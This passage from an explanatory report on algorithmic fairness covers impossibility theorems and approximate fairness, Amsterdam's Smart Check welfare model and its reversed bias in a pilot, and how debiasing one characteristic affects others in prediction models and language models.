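The theorems rule out exact equality on all these measures when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. People often draw stronger conclusions. Green writes that an algorithm fair by one standard will inevitably be unfair by another. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson concludes that "There is no such thing as an unbiased program," as quoted in Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021).

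Improving a system on one measure does not always make it worse on another. Suppose better data allowed the model in the example to find the same true cases while wrongly flagging only 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. The false positive rates would fall to 12% and 4%, narrowing the gap from 13.3 points to 8. The gap in selection rates would shrink from 20 points to 18. The true positive rates would still be equal, and so would the positive predictive values, which would rise to 83%.

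The false positive rate in group A would still be three times the rate in group B. The identity keeps this ratio fixed as long as the other two measures are equal. Someone who judges by this ratio would therefore see no progress, although 40 fewer innocent people in group A would be flagged.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show when bias merely moves between measures. They add up a model's gaps in calibration and in average scores, giving more weight to gaps where both groups have many members. For yes-or-no outcomes, the total is:

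total unfairness = mean squared error × (group A's share of the true cases − group A's share of everyone else)

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a prediction and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The formula requires predictions calibrated for the whole population. For a model that only flags people, the prediction is the share of true cases among everyone who got the same result.

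In the worked example, group A makes up two thirds of the true cases and 40% of the other people, a difference of 0.267. Multiplying that by the mean squared error, 0.174, gives a total unfairness of 0.046. Lowering group B's threshold raises the total to 0.049, so that correction shifts unfairness and adds a little. Using better data lowers the total to 0.042.

A correction that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. If it makes predictions less accurate, total unfairness rises. Elzayn and Goldin tested standard debiasing methods on the COMPAS data and found that methods that reduced one gap tended to increase both another gap and the total. But when they gave models more information about each defendant, accuracy improved and the total fell.

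This supports the view that bias merely shifts, but only for some corrections. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel out in the total, so a small total can hide large gaps. If the labels are wrong, a model can match them more closely without becoming fairer.

Some of the theorems' other assumptions can fail:

- **Yes-or-no outcomes.** Elzayn and Goldin describe a model that predicts a quantity from 0 to 1 and knows only whether it is above or below one half. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half its members have the same range of outcomes as everyone else. The model predicts 0.75 or 0.25. It meets both kinds of fairness requirement, although the groups have different averages and its predictions are imperfect.
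- **Fixed behaviour.** People may change what they do in response to a model, which can change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that, in a theoretical model of such responses, equal error rates and equal predictive values can hold together.
- **A single stage.** A score can be calibrated while the final decisions based on it have equal error rates, as Raghavan explains. The flags themselves would still have unequal predictive values, so this helps only if calibration matters for the score and not for the decision.

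Changing the data to make the base rates look equal is less promising. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study that did this with hiring data. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from a hiring audit.

### How close can a system come?

An employer or a court may not need each measure to be exactly equal between groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when small differences are allowed.

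Accepting small differences between groups on several measures can prevent a large difference on one. If the base rates are 50% and 40%, and both groups have a PPV of 75% and a TPR of 60%, the false positive rates are 20% and 13.3%, a gap of almost 7 points. If the PPV is instead 77% in the first group and 73% in the second, and the TPR is 58% and 61%, the false positive rates become 17.3% and 15.0%. No gap on any of the three measures is then larger than 4 points.

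Bell and colleagues allowed differences of 5 points and found many combinations like this when the base rates were up to 10 points apart, and sometimes when they were up to 20 points apart. They then tested 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race, using five real datasets. In 29 of the pairings, they found a group of people to select that approximately satisfied all three measures without making the selection less accurate.

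Base rates near 50% made this easier. In American survey data, the base rates for long commutes differed by 20.6 points between racial groups, yet solutions existed for selecting anywhere from 5% to 55% of people. For a German-language exam in Ukraine, the base rates were 27% for rural students and 8.6% for urban ones, and no solution existed.

However, the program that searched for these selections had access to the true outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that fair selections exist, but not that anyone could train a model to find them for new people. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is an open problem.

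Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, which says that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. This is compatible with Bell and colleagues' results because a 5-point tolerance is loose enough to allow a moderate difference in base rates.

Smola and Smola calculate a minimum for a different pair of measures. The gap in selection rates, plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, must be at least:

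difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

This must hold for each group's TPR and FPR. In the original worked example, group B gives the higher minimum, 25% of 53 points, or about 13 points. The model's total is 33 points, so the formula allows a lower total, although the data may not allow a model to reach the minimum. If the base rates differed by only 10 points, the minimum for equally informative flags would be about 5 points.

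Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of fairness tests can guarantee that a model is fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and still fail another. But their definition of a test is very broad. It covers any difference in the groups' average characteristics, and nobody would call most of those differences unfair. The undetected difference also tends to shrink as the list grows. On the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after the two most informative tests.

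### Does fairness require all of these measures?

Hedden argues instead that most of the measures are not requirements of fairness. If so, a model can fail them without treating anyone unfairly, and the theorems do not describe a moral dilemma.

His argument uses people who each have a coin with a known chance of landing heads. In a version with simpler numbers, room A has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance. Room B has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. An algorithm reads the chance from each coin and predicts heads whenever it is above 50%. About half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. But among coins that land tails, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for about 10% in room A and 40% in room B.

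Hedden concludes that the algorithm is fair despite its unequal error rates, because it ignores which room people are in and nobody could make better predictions. He considers eleven measures and argues that a fair algorithm can fail all of them at once except calibration, which may be a real requirement of fairness. Failing the others can still be evidence of unfairness, so a gap between groups might prompt someone to check for false labels.

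In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with three colleagues. Hedden's algorithm uses each coin's own chance of heads, but a model used in court or by a bank usually predicts what one person will do from data about other people. Hertweck and her colleagues argue that this difference matters morally, and that fairness measures that are unnecessary for the coins may be necessary for such models.

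The reply is strongest where a model is less accurate for one group because its designers collected poorer data about that group. Nobody in Hedden's example could have made the coins in room B more predictable, but a bank can often learn more about its applicants. According to Raghavan, researchers who developed methods for equalising error rates have argued that requiring equal rates gives organisations a reason to collect better data.

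Calibration alone is also a weak protection against unfairness. In the worked example, a model could score everyone in group A at 50% and everyone in group B at 25%, and both scores would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 40%, the model would flag everyone in group A and nobody in group B, purely because of their group. Hedden treats calibration only as a possible requirement for fairness, so he does not have to call this model fair.

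The legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects more generally that calibration concerns what to believe about someone, while fairness concerns how to treat them. As Raghavan explains, she looks instead at how a system balances wrongly flagging people against missing true cases. If that balance differs between groups, the decision-maker may care less about mistakes that affect one of them. Hedden can partly agree, because he is assessing predictions and accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

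### Changing the decision instead

Green thinks the conflict between measures should lead people to reconsider the decision itself. He calls the usual approach "formal" because it covers only how a system treats people when it makes a decision. A college might assess every applicant by the same standard and still reproduce racial inequality, because some applicants attended much worse schools.

He proposes a "substantive" approach, in which governments would reduce both the social inequalities that make base rates differ and the harm that decisions do to the people they go against. The first would move a system towards equal base rates, one of the exceptions to the theorems. The second would leave the conflict in place but make it matter less. For example, if a court responded to a high-risk score by offering support instead of jail, a false positive would do much less harm to an innocent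 defendant.

Raghavan agrees that unequal errors may be less troubling when a prediction leads to help. But he notes that the theorems still apply to predictions about who needs help, and that people the model misses lose out if help is scarce. He also doubts that companies have the expertise or incentive to correct social inequalities. Green himself accepts that deciding which reforms would correct them is difficult and politically contested.

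Such reforms could also take many years. In the meantime, an organisation that keeps using predictions has to decide which gaps matter most, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model.

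## What happened when Amsterdam corrected its welfare model?

Amsterdam had to choose between measures of fairness when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The city corrected it, and the gap almost disappeared in tests. But when the corrected model screened live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often instead.

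The reversal was real, but the correction cannot have been its only cause. Much of the evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports, which investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals. The staff could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Their new results for the corrected model also differed from those in the city's earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, although Lighthouse Reports considered the two substantively the same.

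### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a scandal broke over the Dutch child-care benefits system. Officials using a risk-profiling algorithm had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

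Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city was more interested in keeping people out of debt than in catching fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

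Normally, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening, but people would still make the decisions. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department decided whether to grant the benefit.

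The model was an "explainable boosting machine". It calculates a separate score for each input and adds the scores together, as Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) explain in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, an article in a Dutch law journal. Staff could therefore see how much each of the 15 inputs added to an applicant's total. But how the model arrives at each score is still opaque, and Meuwese and colleagues doubt that an applicant could use such an explanation to challenge a decision.

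The inputs included an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcode, which could have been a proxy for ethnic background.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

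The city chose to judge fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people in the group. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so they wanted to spread that burden evenly between groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

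### The first model

The city first tested Smart Check on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In this "pre-pilot", the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

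Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The figures probably come from the pre-pilot, because the false positive share is 1.29 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, which matches the reported 30% gap. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share that did not deserve investigation, which is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. The other 60% and 47% did deserve it. Those rates are close to those in the training data but far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so the figures do not describe ordinary applicants.

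The gap was 4 percentage points on the city's chosen measure, the false positive share, but 18 points among innocent applicants, meaning those who did not deserve investigation. The figures differ because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group was innocent, at least according to the labels. Equalising the false positive share would therefore still have left innocent non-Dutch applicants at greater risk of being flagged. If the share had been 15% in both groups, the model would have flagged 37% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 28% of innocent Dutch ones.

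The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had wrongly investigated Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. The model's errors were in the opposite direction on both characteristics, so by this measure it had not simply copied the caseworkers' bias.

Rambachan and Roth's work on biased police searches suggests one explanation. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants and women on weaker suspicion, a model trained on the results would learn that these groups were less likely to have submitted a faulty application. Alternatively, investigators may have judged non-Dutch people and men more harshly, so that the labels were wrong. The published figures fit both explanations.

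### The correction

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. The procedure had four steps:

1. Divide the past investigations into four sets, according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality and whether the label was "investigation-worthy".
2. Give more weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality, and to non-Western applicants who were not investigation-worthy.
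3. Give less weight to the other two sets.
4. Train the model again, so that mistakes on the heavier records cost more.

The weights weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and an investigation-worthy application, without changing any labels or giving the model access to nationality. This made proxies for nationality less useful for the model's predictions.

In tests, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city had not tried to correct other gaps, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city reported in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost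 all sensitive characteristics.

Reweighting increased disparities on measures and for groups that the city had not targeted. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Fairness measures often conflict in this way when base rates differ. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

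### The live pilot

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although the city says it began in April. Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants substantially more often than non-Dutch ones. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged.

The model performed badly in other ways too. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation.

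The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, contradicts Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance. It reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and that the model seemed to perform better. It says the bias analysis could not establish whether the model discriminated. Outsiders can check Lighthouse Reports' account more easily because it published the code and totals behind its analysis, but both accounts rely on the city's records.

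### Why did the gap reverse?

The city may have overcorrected, as reweighting can do. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) applied it to 3,000 simulated datasets. In one setting, a decision-tree model missed true cases at almost the same rate in both groups before reweighting. Afterwards, the gap was 4.3 percentage points, against the group with the higher base rate. However, their models could use group membership as an input, which Smart Check could not. The researchers warn that the effect may differ when a model has only proxies for group membership.

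Amsterdam's corrected model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost equally in tests but unequally in the pilot. The model was the same in both, so something else must have changed, and overcorrection alone does not explain the result. The gap between men and women is further evidence. The city had not corrected for sex, and after reweighting the model still made more errors against men in tests, but in the pilot it made more against women.

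The correction may still have contributed to the reversal. Suppose conditions in the pilot shifted the gap 4 points against Dutch applicants. The original model started with a 4-point gap against non-Dutch applicants, so it would have ended near zero. The corrected model started near zero, so it would have ended with a 4-point gap against Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports compares the original model in the pre-pilot with the corrected model in the pilot, so both the model and the applications differ. Running both versions on the same live applications would separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the pilot conditions.

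The applicants in the pilot may have differed from earlier ones, since more than a year separated the last pre-pilot application from the pilot. If, for example, a larger share of honest Dutch applicants in 2023 had several registered addresses or had claimed benefits before, the model could have flagged more of them without any change in its scoring. Comparing applicants from the two periods on the model's 15 inputs would test this.

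The threshold explains the poor performance better than it explains the reversal. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low, which is unsurprising for a model trained on data in which more than half of the cases were investigation-worthy. Raising it would have reduced wrongful flags. But a population with more innocent people should have produced a gap against non-Dutch applicants, and the pilot's gap was against Dutch applicants. In the earlier example with equal shares of 15%, the model flagged 37% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 28% of innocent Dutch ones. If it kept those rates in a population where 90% of both groups were innocent, it would wrongly flag about a third of all non-Dutch applicants and a quarter of all Dutch ones.

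Subjective labels could have affected the pilot as well as the training data. A flag counted as a mistake only if city staff decided that the application had not deserved investigation. If they were quicker to confirm suspicions about non-Dutch people and men, fewer flags against those groups would have counted as mistakes. This would help explain why the pilot's errors affected the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had. But people also judged the cases before the pilot, so this explanation requires their standards to have changed in between. They may have changed because only the pilot had consequences for applicants.

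Chance is also a serious possibility. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the relative difference would still be 22%, but a gap that large would arise only about one time in 30. So the 22% figure means little without the group sizes and the rates of wrongful flags.

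Even the first model's bias is less certain than it looks on the city's chosen measure, the false positive share. If the percentages in the table come from simple counts, they require at least 345 non-Dutch applicants and 1,599 Dutch ones. With groups that small, chance would produce a 4-point gap in the false positive share about 6% of the time. With larger groups, chance would be a less likely explanation. The 18-point gap in false positive rates would be very hard to explain by chance even with the smallest groups.

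The city's bias test therefore did not guarantee how the model would behave a year later with different applicants. This is a serious weakness in a correction, but it does not show that reducing bias against one group must create bias against another. In the tests, the targeted gap closed without reversing.

### What the participants concluded

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project before the pilot. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, opposed it. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop because the model threatened citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to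 the lack of democratic control. In response, the city removed age and other variables but continued the project.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who advised the city, doubted that reweighting could make the model fair. He warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. In November 2023, he recommended ending the project, arguing that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify that risk. He suggested the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

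Some of the people who worked on Smart Check thought it could still be improved. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing, though he accepted that the city could not say "definitely" that the model was not discriminating. Bodaar came to think the city had started with a system that was too complicated, and said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

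Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city had required that the model not discriminate, and nobody could show for certain that it didn't. A few months later, he told a council meeting that if a pilot were to show "enormous bias" in the algorithm, he would find that very difficult to justify. The city council agreed with the decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

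The welfare office was still biased after Amsterdam stopped the model. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose errors had also affected women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that many of de Zwart's objections applied to the caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this.

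Groot Wassink addressed the caseworkers' bias in a 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. He wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely, because everyone has some, and that a second employee checks each welfare decision. He also announced a trial in which enforcement staff would add randomly chosen checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see how much bias affected their work.

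## Does correcting bias on one characteristic worsen it on others?

Correcting bias on one characteristic can increase bias on another, reduce it, or leave it unchanged. The result depends partly on how the groups overlap and partly on the method. In Amsterdam, for example, reweighting widened a gap between parents and other applicants.

### How reweighting changes a gap it does not target

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give a formula for the weight of each training record:

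w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it. The weight is therefore above 1 for combinations that are rarer than expected and below 1 for those that are more common.

Suppose a city has records of 1,000 past welfare investigations. The numbers are invented.

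| | Applicants | Labelled suspicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch parents | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Other Dutch applicants | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| Non-Dutch parents | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Other non-Dutch applicants | 300 | 180 | 60% |

Investigators labelled 40% of Dutch applicants, 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 48% of all applicants suspicious. Dutch applicants make up 60% of the records, so if nationality and label were unrelated, 0.6 × 0.48 = 28.8% of the records would belong to Dutch applicants labelled suspicious. Only 24% do, so each of those records gets a weight of 0.288 / 0.24 = 1.2. The weights are 0.87 for other Dutch records, 0.8 for non-Dutch records labelled suspicious and 1.3 for other non-Dutch records. In the weighted data, 48% of each group is labelled suspicious.

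The formula does not include whether an applicant has children, but the weights still affect parents. Before reweighting, 160 of the 300 parents were suspicious, or 53.3%, compared with 45.7% of other applicants. Afterwards, suspicious parents have a total weight of 100 × 1.2 + 60 × 0.8 = 168, out of 306.7 for all parents. Their share rises to 54.8%, while the share for other applicants falls to 45.0%. The gap between parents and others grows from 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points.

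This happens because two thirds of the parents are Dutch, compared with 57% of the other applicants. Investigators were less suspicious of Dutch people, which lowered the average suspicion of parents and hid part of the gap against them. Removing the Dutch advantage through reweighting exposed more of that gap.

A different overlap would have the opposite effect. Suppose only 100 of the Dutch applicants and 200 of the non-Dutch applicants were parents, and the percentages in the table's last column stayed the same. Reweighting by nationality would then narrow the gap between parents and others from 14.5 points to 6.3.

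Even in the first version, the gap between nationalities falls by 20 points and the gap between parents and others grows by only 2.2, so most of the bias has not moved to parents. These figures describe the training data. A model's predictions will tend to follow them, but how closely depends on what its inputs reveal about nationality and children.

### How common are harmful spillovers in prediction models?

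*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) measured how often spillovers occur. The researchers applied 11 debiasing methods to five standard datasets on income, reoffending, credit default and the use of health care. Each dataset records two protected characteristics, such as sex and race. They corrected for one characteristic and measured the gap on the other, using four types of model and three measures of fairness. This gave 120 scenarios for each method, each repeated 20 times with different divisions of the data.

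The gap on the untargeted characteristic widened in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. These figures count any widening, however small. If a correction affected the untargeted characteristic only by chance, the gap would widen about half the time, so the average is not much higher than chance.

A stricter count includes only statistically significant changes with a large effect, which occurred in 29.1% of scenarios on average. "Large" means the gap was consistently wider across the 20 repetitions, even if only by a few percentage points.

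The average also hides big differences between methods:

| Method | Untargeted gap widened | Widened with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE (adds artificial records to balance the groups) | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification (changes uncertain decisions) | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Equalized odds processing (adjusts the model's outputs) | 22.5% | 3.3% |

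Chen and colleagues explain why reject option classification does badly. The method finds people for whom the model's prediction is uncertain, then gives good outcomes to those in the disadvantaged group and bad outcomes to those in the advantaged group. When it is used to correct bias by sex, the uncertain predictions tend to be for white women and non-white men, because each group has one advantage and one disadvantage. The correction therefore gives good outcomes to white women and bad outcomes to non-white men, which widens the gap between races.

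Reweighting rarely had a large effect on the second characteristic. The mechanism in the welfare example is real, but it was usually weak in these datasets.

Chen and colleagues also found that harm was more common where people disadvantaged on one characteristic tended to be advantaged on the other, like the parents in the first version of the example. In the credit data, which had the most negative correlation between the two characteristics, the gap on the untargeted characteristic widened in about 80% of cases. In the reoffending data, where the correlation was positive, it widened in about 37% of cases.

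But overlap cannot be the whole explanation. All the correlations were weak, from −0.07 to 0.10. The two health-care datasets had nearly the same correlation, yet the untargeted gap widened in about 69% of cases in one and 50% in the other.

### Do language models show the same effect?

Correcting a language model's bias on one characteristic could affect its bias on others if the model's internal representations of those characteristics overlap. For example, text about religion often also mentions ethnicity and gender roles, so changing what a model has learned about gender might affect what it has learned about religion. Nobody can predict these spillovers by counting how groups overlap, because language models do not learn from a table of applicants.

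Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, tested this in 160 experiments, one for each combination of ten models, four debiasing techniques and four targets (gender, race, religion and profession). One technique was an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Two others removed a pattern linked to the target from the model's internal calculations, and the fourth edited some of the model's weights. After each correction, the researchers tested the model on all four kinds of bias.

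The researchers used StereoSet, a benchmark that measures the probability a model assigns to different continuations of a sentence. One item begins "My neighbor is Hispanic." The stereotyped continuation is "He doesn't speak English," and the alternative is "He went to college and is a teacher." A third, irrelevant continuation about dogs' tails tests whether the model favours continuations that fit the context. A model with no preference for stereotypes should assign the stereotyped continuation a higher probability than the alternative in half of the items.

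The corrections significantly improved the target's score in only 20.6% of the experiments. They significantly worsened the score in 31.5% of the tests on other characteristics. This looks like strong evidence that debiasing does more harm than good, but the score mixes bias with general competence:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of items in which the model prefers at least one relevant continuation to the irrelevant one. S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the alternative. Suppose a model starts with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60, which gives a score of 72. If a correction lowers coherence to 75 and S to 55, the score falls to 67.5. The correction has made the model worse at language, but it has also halved the distance between S and the neutral value of 50. The 31.5% can therefore include cases in which bias on the other characteristic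 fell.

Results on the stereotype measure alone are more mixed. Editing the weights reduced the preference for stereotypes on the targeted characteristic in 72.5% of runs, but the other three techniques did so in only 35% to 45%. Many of the experiments therefore show corrections failing rather than moving bias elsewhere. Some successful runs increased stereotyping on other characteristics, while others reduced it there too. The three largest reductions on other characteristics all came from weight editing, though in one of them coherence also fell by more than 20%.

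StereoSet is a disputed test. In the item about the Hispanic neighbour, the two continuations are not opposites, so a model might prefer one for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found spelling and grammar errors in the benchmark and questioned whether all its stereotypes are harmful. StereoSet also has only 78 usable items about religion, so changing one answer moves S by 1.3 points. This may help explain why religion showed both the largest harmful and the largest beneficial spillovers.

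The paper's title refers to the "no free lunch" theorems, which are about learning in general and do not imply that reducing gender bias must increase religious bias.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used a form of post-training instead. They trained three models to prefer the correct answer to an incorrect one on 3,847 questions about gender from a benchmark called BBQ. They then tested the models on other questions about gender and on questions about race, age, disability and other characteristics.

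In one BBQ question, a couple must choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good preschool teacher. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and BBQ calls this kind of question ambiguous. In a second version, the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the correct answer is the man.

When the researchers combined the two kinds of question, accuracy rose on every characteristic in all three models. The average increase was 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Training on gender alone had made the models more accurate about race, religion and age as well.

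The ambiguous questions gave a less favourable result for some characteristics. Llama's accuracy fell by 5.6 points on sexual orientation and 4.0 on disability, although it rose by 11.6 on race. Physical appearance was the only characteristic on which all three models became significantly worse:

| Correct answers about physical appearance | Ambiguous: before | Ambiguous: after | Clear: before | Clear: after |
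|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Training may have made the models more likely to name a person, which would improve their answers when the question contains the answer and worsen them when it does not. But this would not explain why the models improved on ambiguous questions about race.

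The fall in accuracy also does not show that the models relied more on stereotypes, because a wrong answer to an ambiguous question can name either person. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the benchmark's format, since the training and test questions came from the same benchmark. Qwen's results on ambiguous questions need extra caution because they include a p-value of 1.611, and a p-value is a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

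The models in both studies have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and the three that Paraschou and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024. Chand and colleagues found that smaller models generally lost more coherence after debiasing, so their results may overstate the harm to larger models. Both studies show that spillovers can happen in language models, but not how often they happen in current commercial ones. Neither study tested decisions such as whom to hire.

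### People who belong to more than one group

A correction can also close the gap on two characteristics and leave a large one for people who have a particular combination of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrate this with a model that selects only black men and white women. With 100 people in each combination, the results would be:

| | Men | Women | Overall |
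|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 selected | 0 selected | 50% |
| White | 0 selected | 100 selected | 50% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model rejects every black woman and every white man, but an auditor who compared men with women, and then black people with white people, would find no gap in rejection rates.

This example is extreme, so the researchers checked whether something similar happens in real data. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues used four datasets to predict violent crime in American communities, income, students' grades and whether law students pass the bar exam. They trained models to have similar false positive rates across groups for each characteristic separately, then searched for the combination of characteristics with the largest gap in these rates. On three of the datasets, these models left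 much larger gaps than models trained to protect combinations.

However, on every dataset except the one about students' grades, stronger corrections for single characteristics also tended to reduce the worst gap for combinations, though by less than correcting for the combinations directly would. The bias that remained had often been there before the correction.

Checking every combination becomes difficult as the number of characteristics grows. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each further characteristic doubles the number. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is, in general, as hard as a learning problem for which no fast method is guaranteed to work. In practice, ordinary machine learning methods can often find badly treated groups, but they might miss one.

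Nobody can remove the gap for every conceivable group either. The people a model wrongly flags are themselves a group, and its error rate for them is 100%. Requiring equal treatment for all possible groups would therefore rule out any model that makes mistakes, so someone has to decide which groups matter.

### When a gap closes but nobody benefits

Sometimes a correction closes a gap between groups by levelling down, which means making results worse for the group that was better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a model that identifies patients at risk of lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones.

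Suppose the model detects 80% of future cancers in white patients and 60% in black patients. The hospital lowers the threshold for black patients until the model detects 70% of their cancers. Lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. The hospital could close the remaining gap by levelling down, which means raising the threshold for white patients until the model detects only 70% of their cancers too. For every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, the model would then miss 100 more, and no black patient would benefit.

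Developers can make a model worse for the better-served group without intending to. A rule that requires equal detection rates allows 80% for both groups, 70% for both or even zero for both. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some. Moving both detection rates to a middle level therefore tends to reduce accuracy less than raising the worse-served group's rate all the way to the other's.

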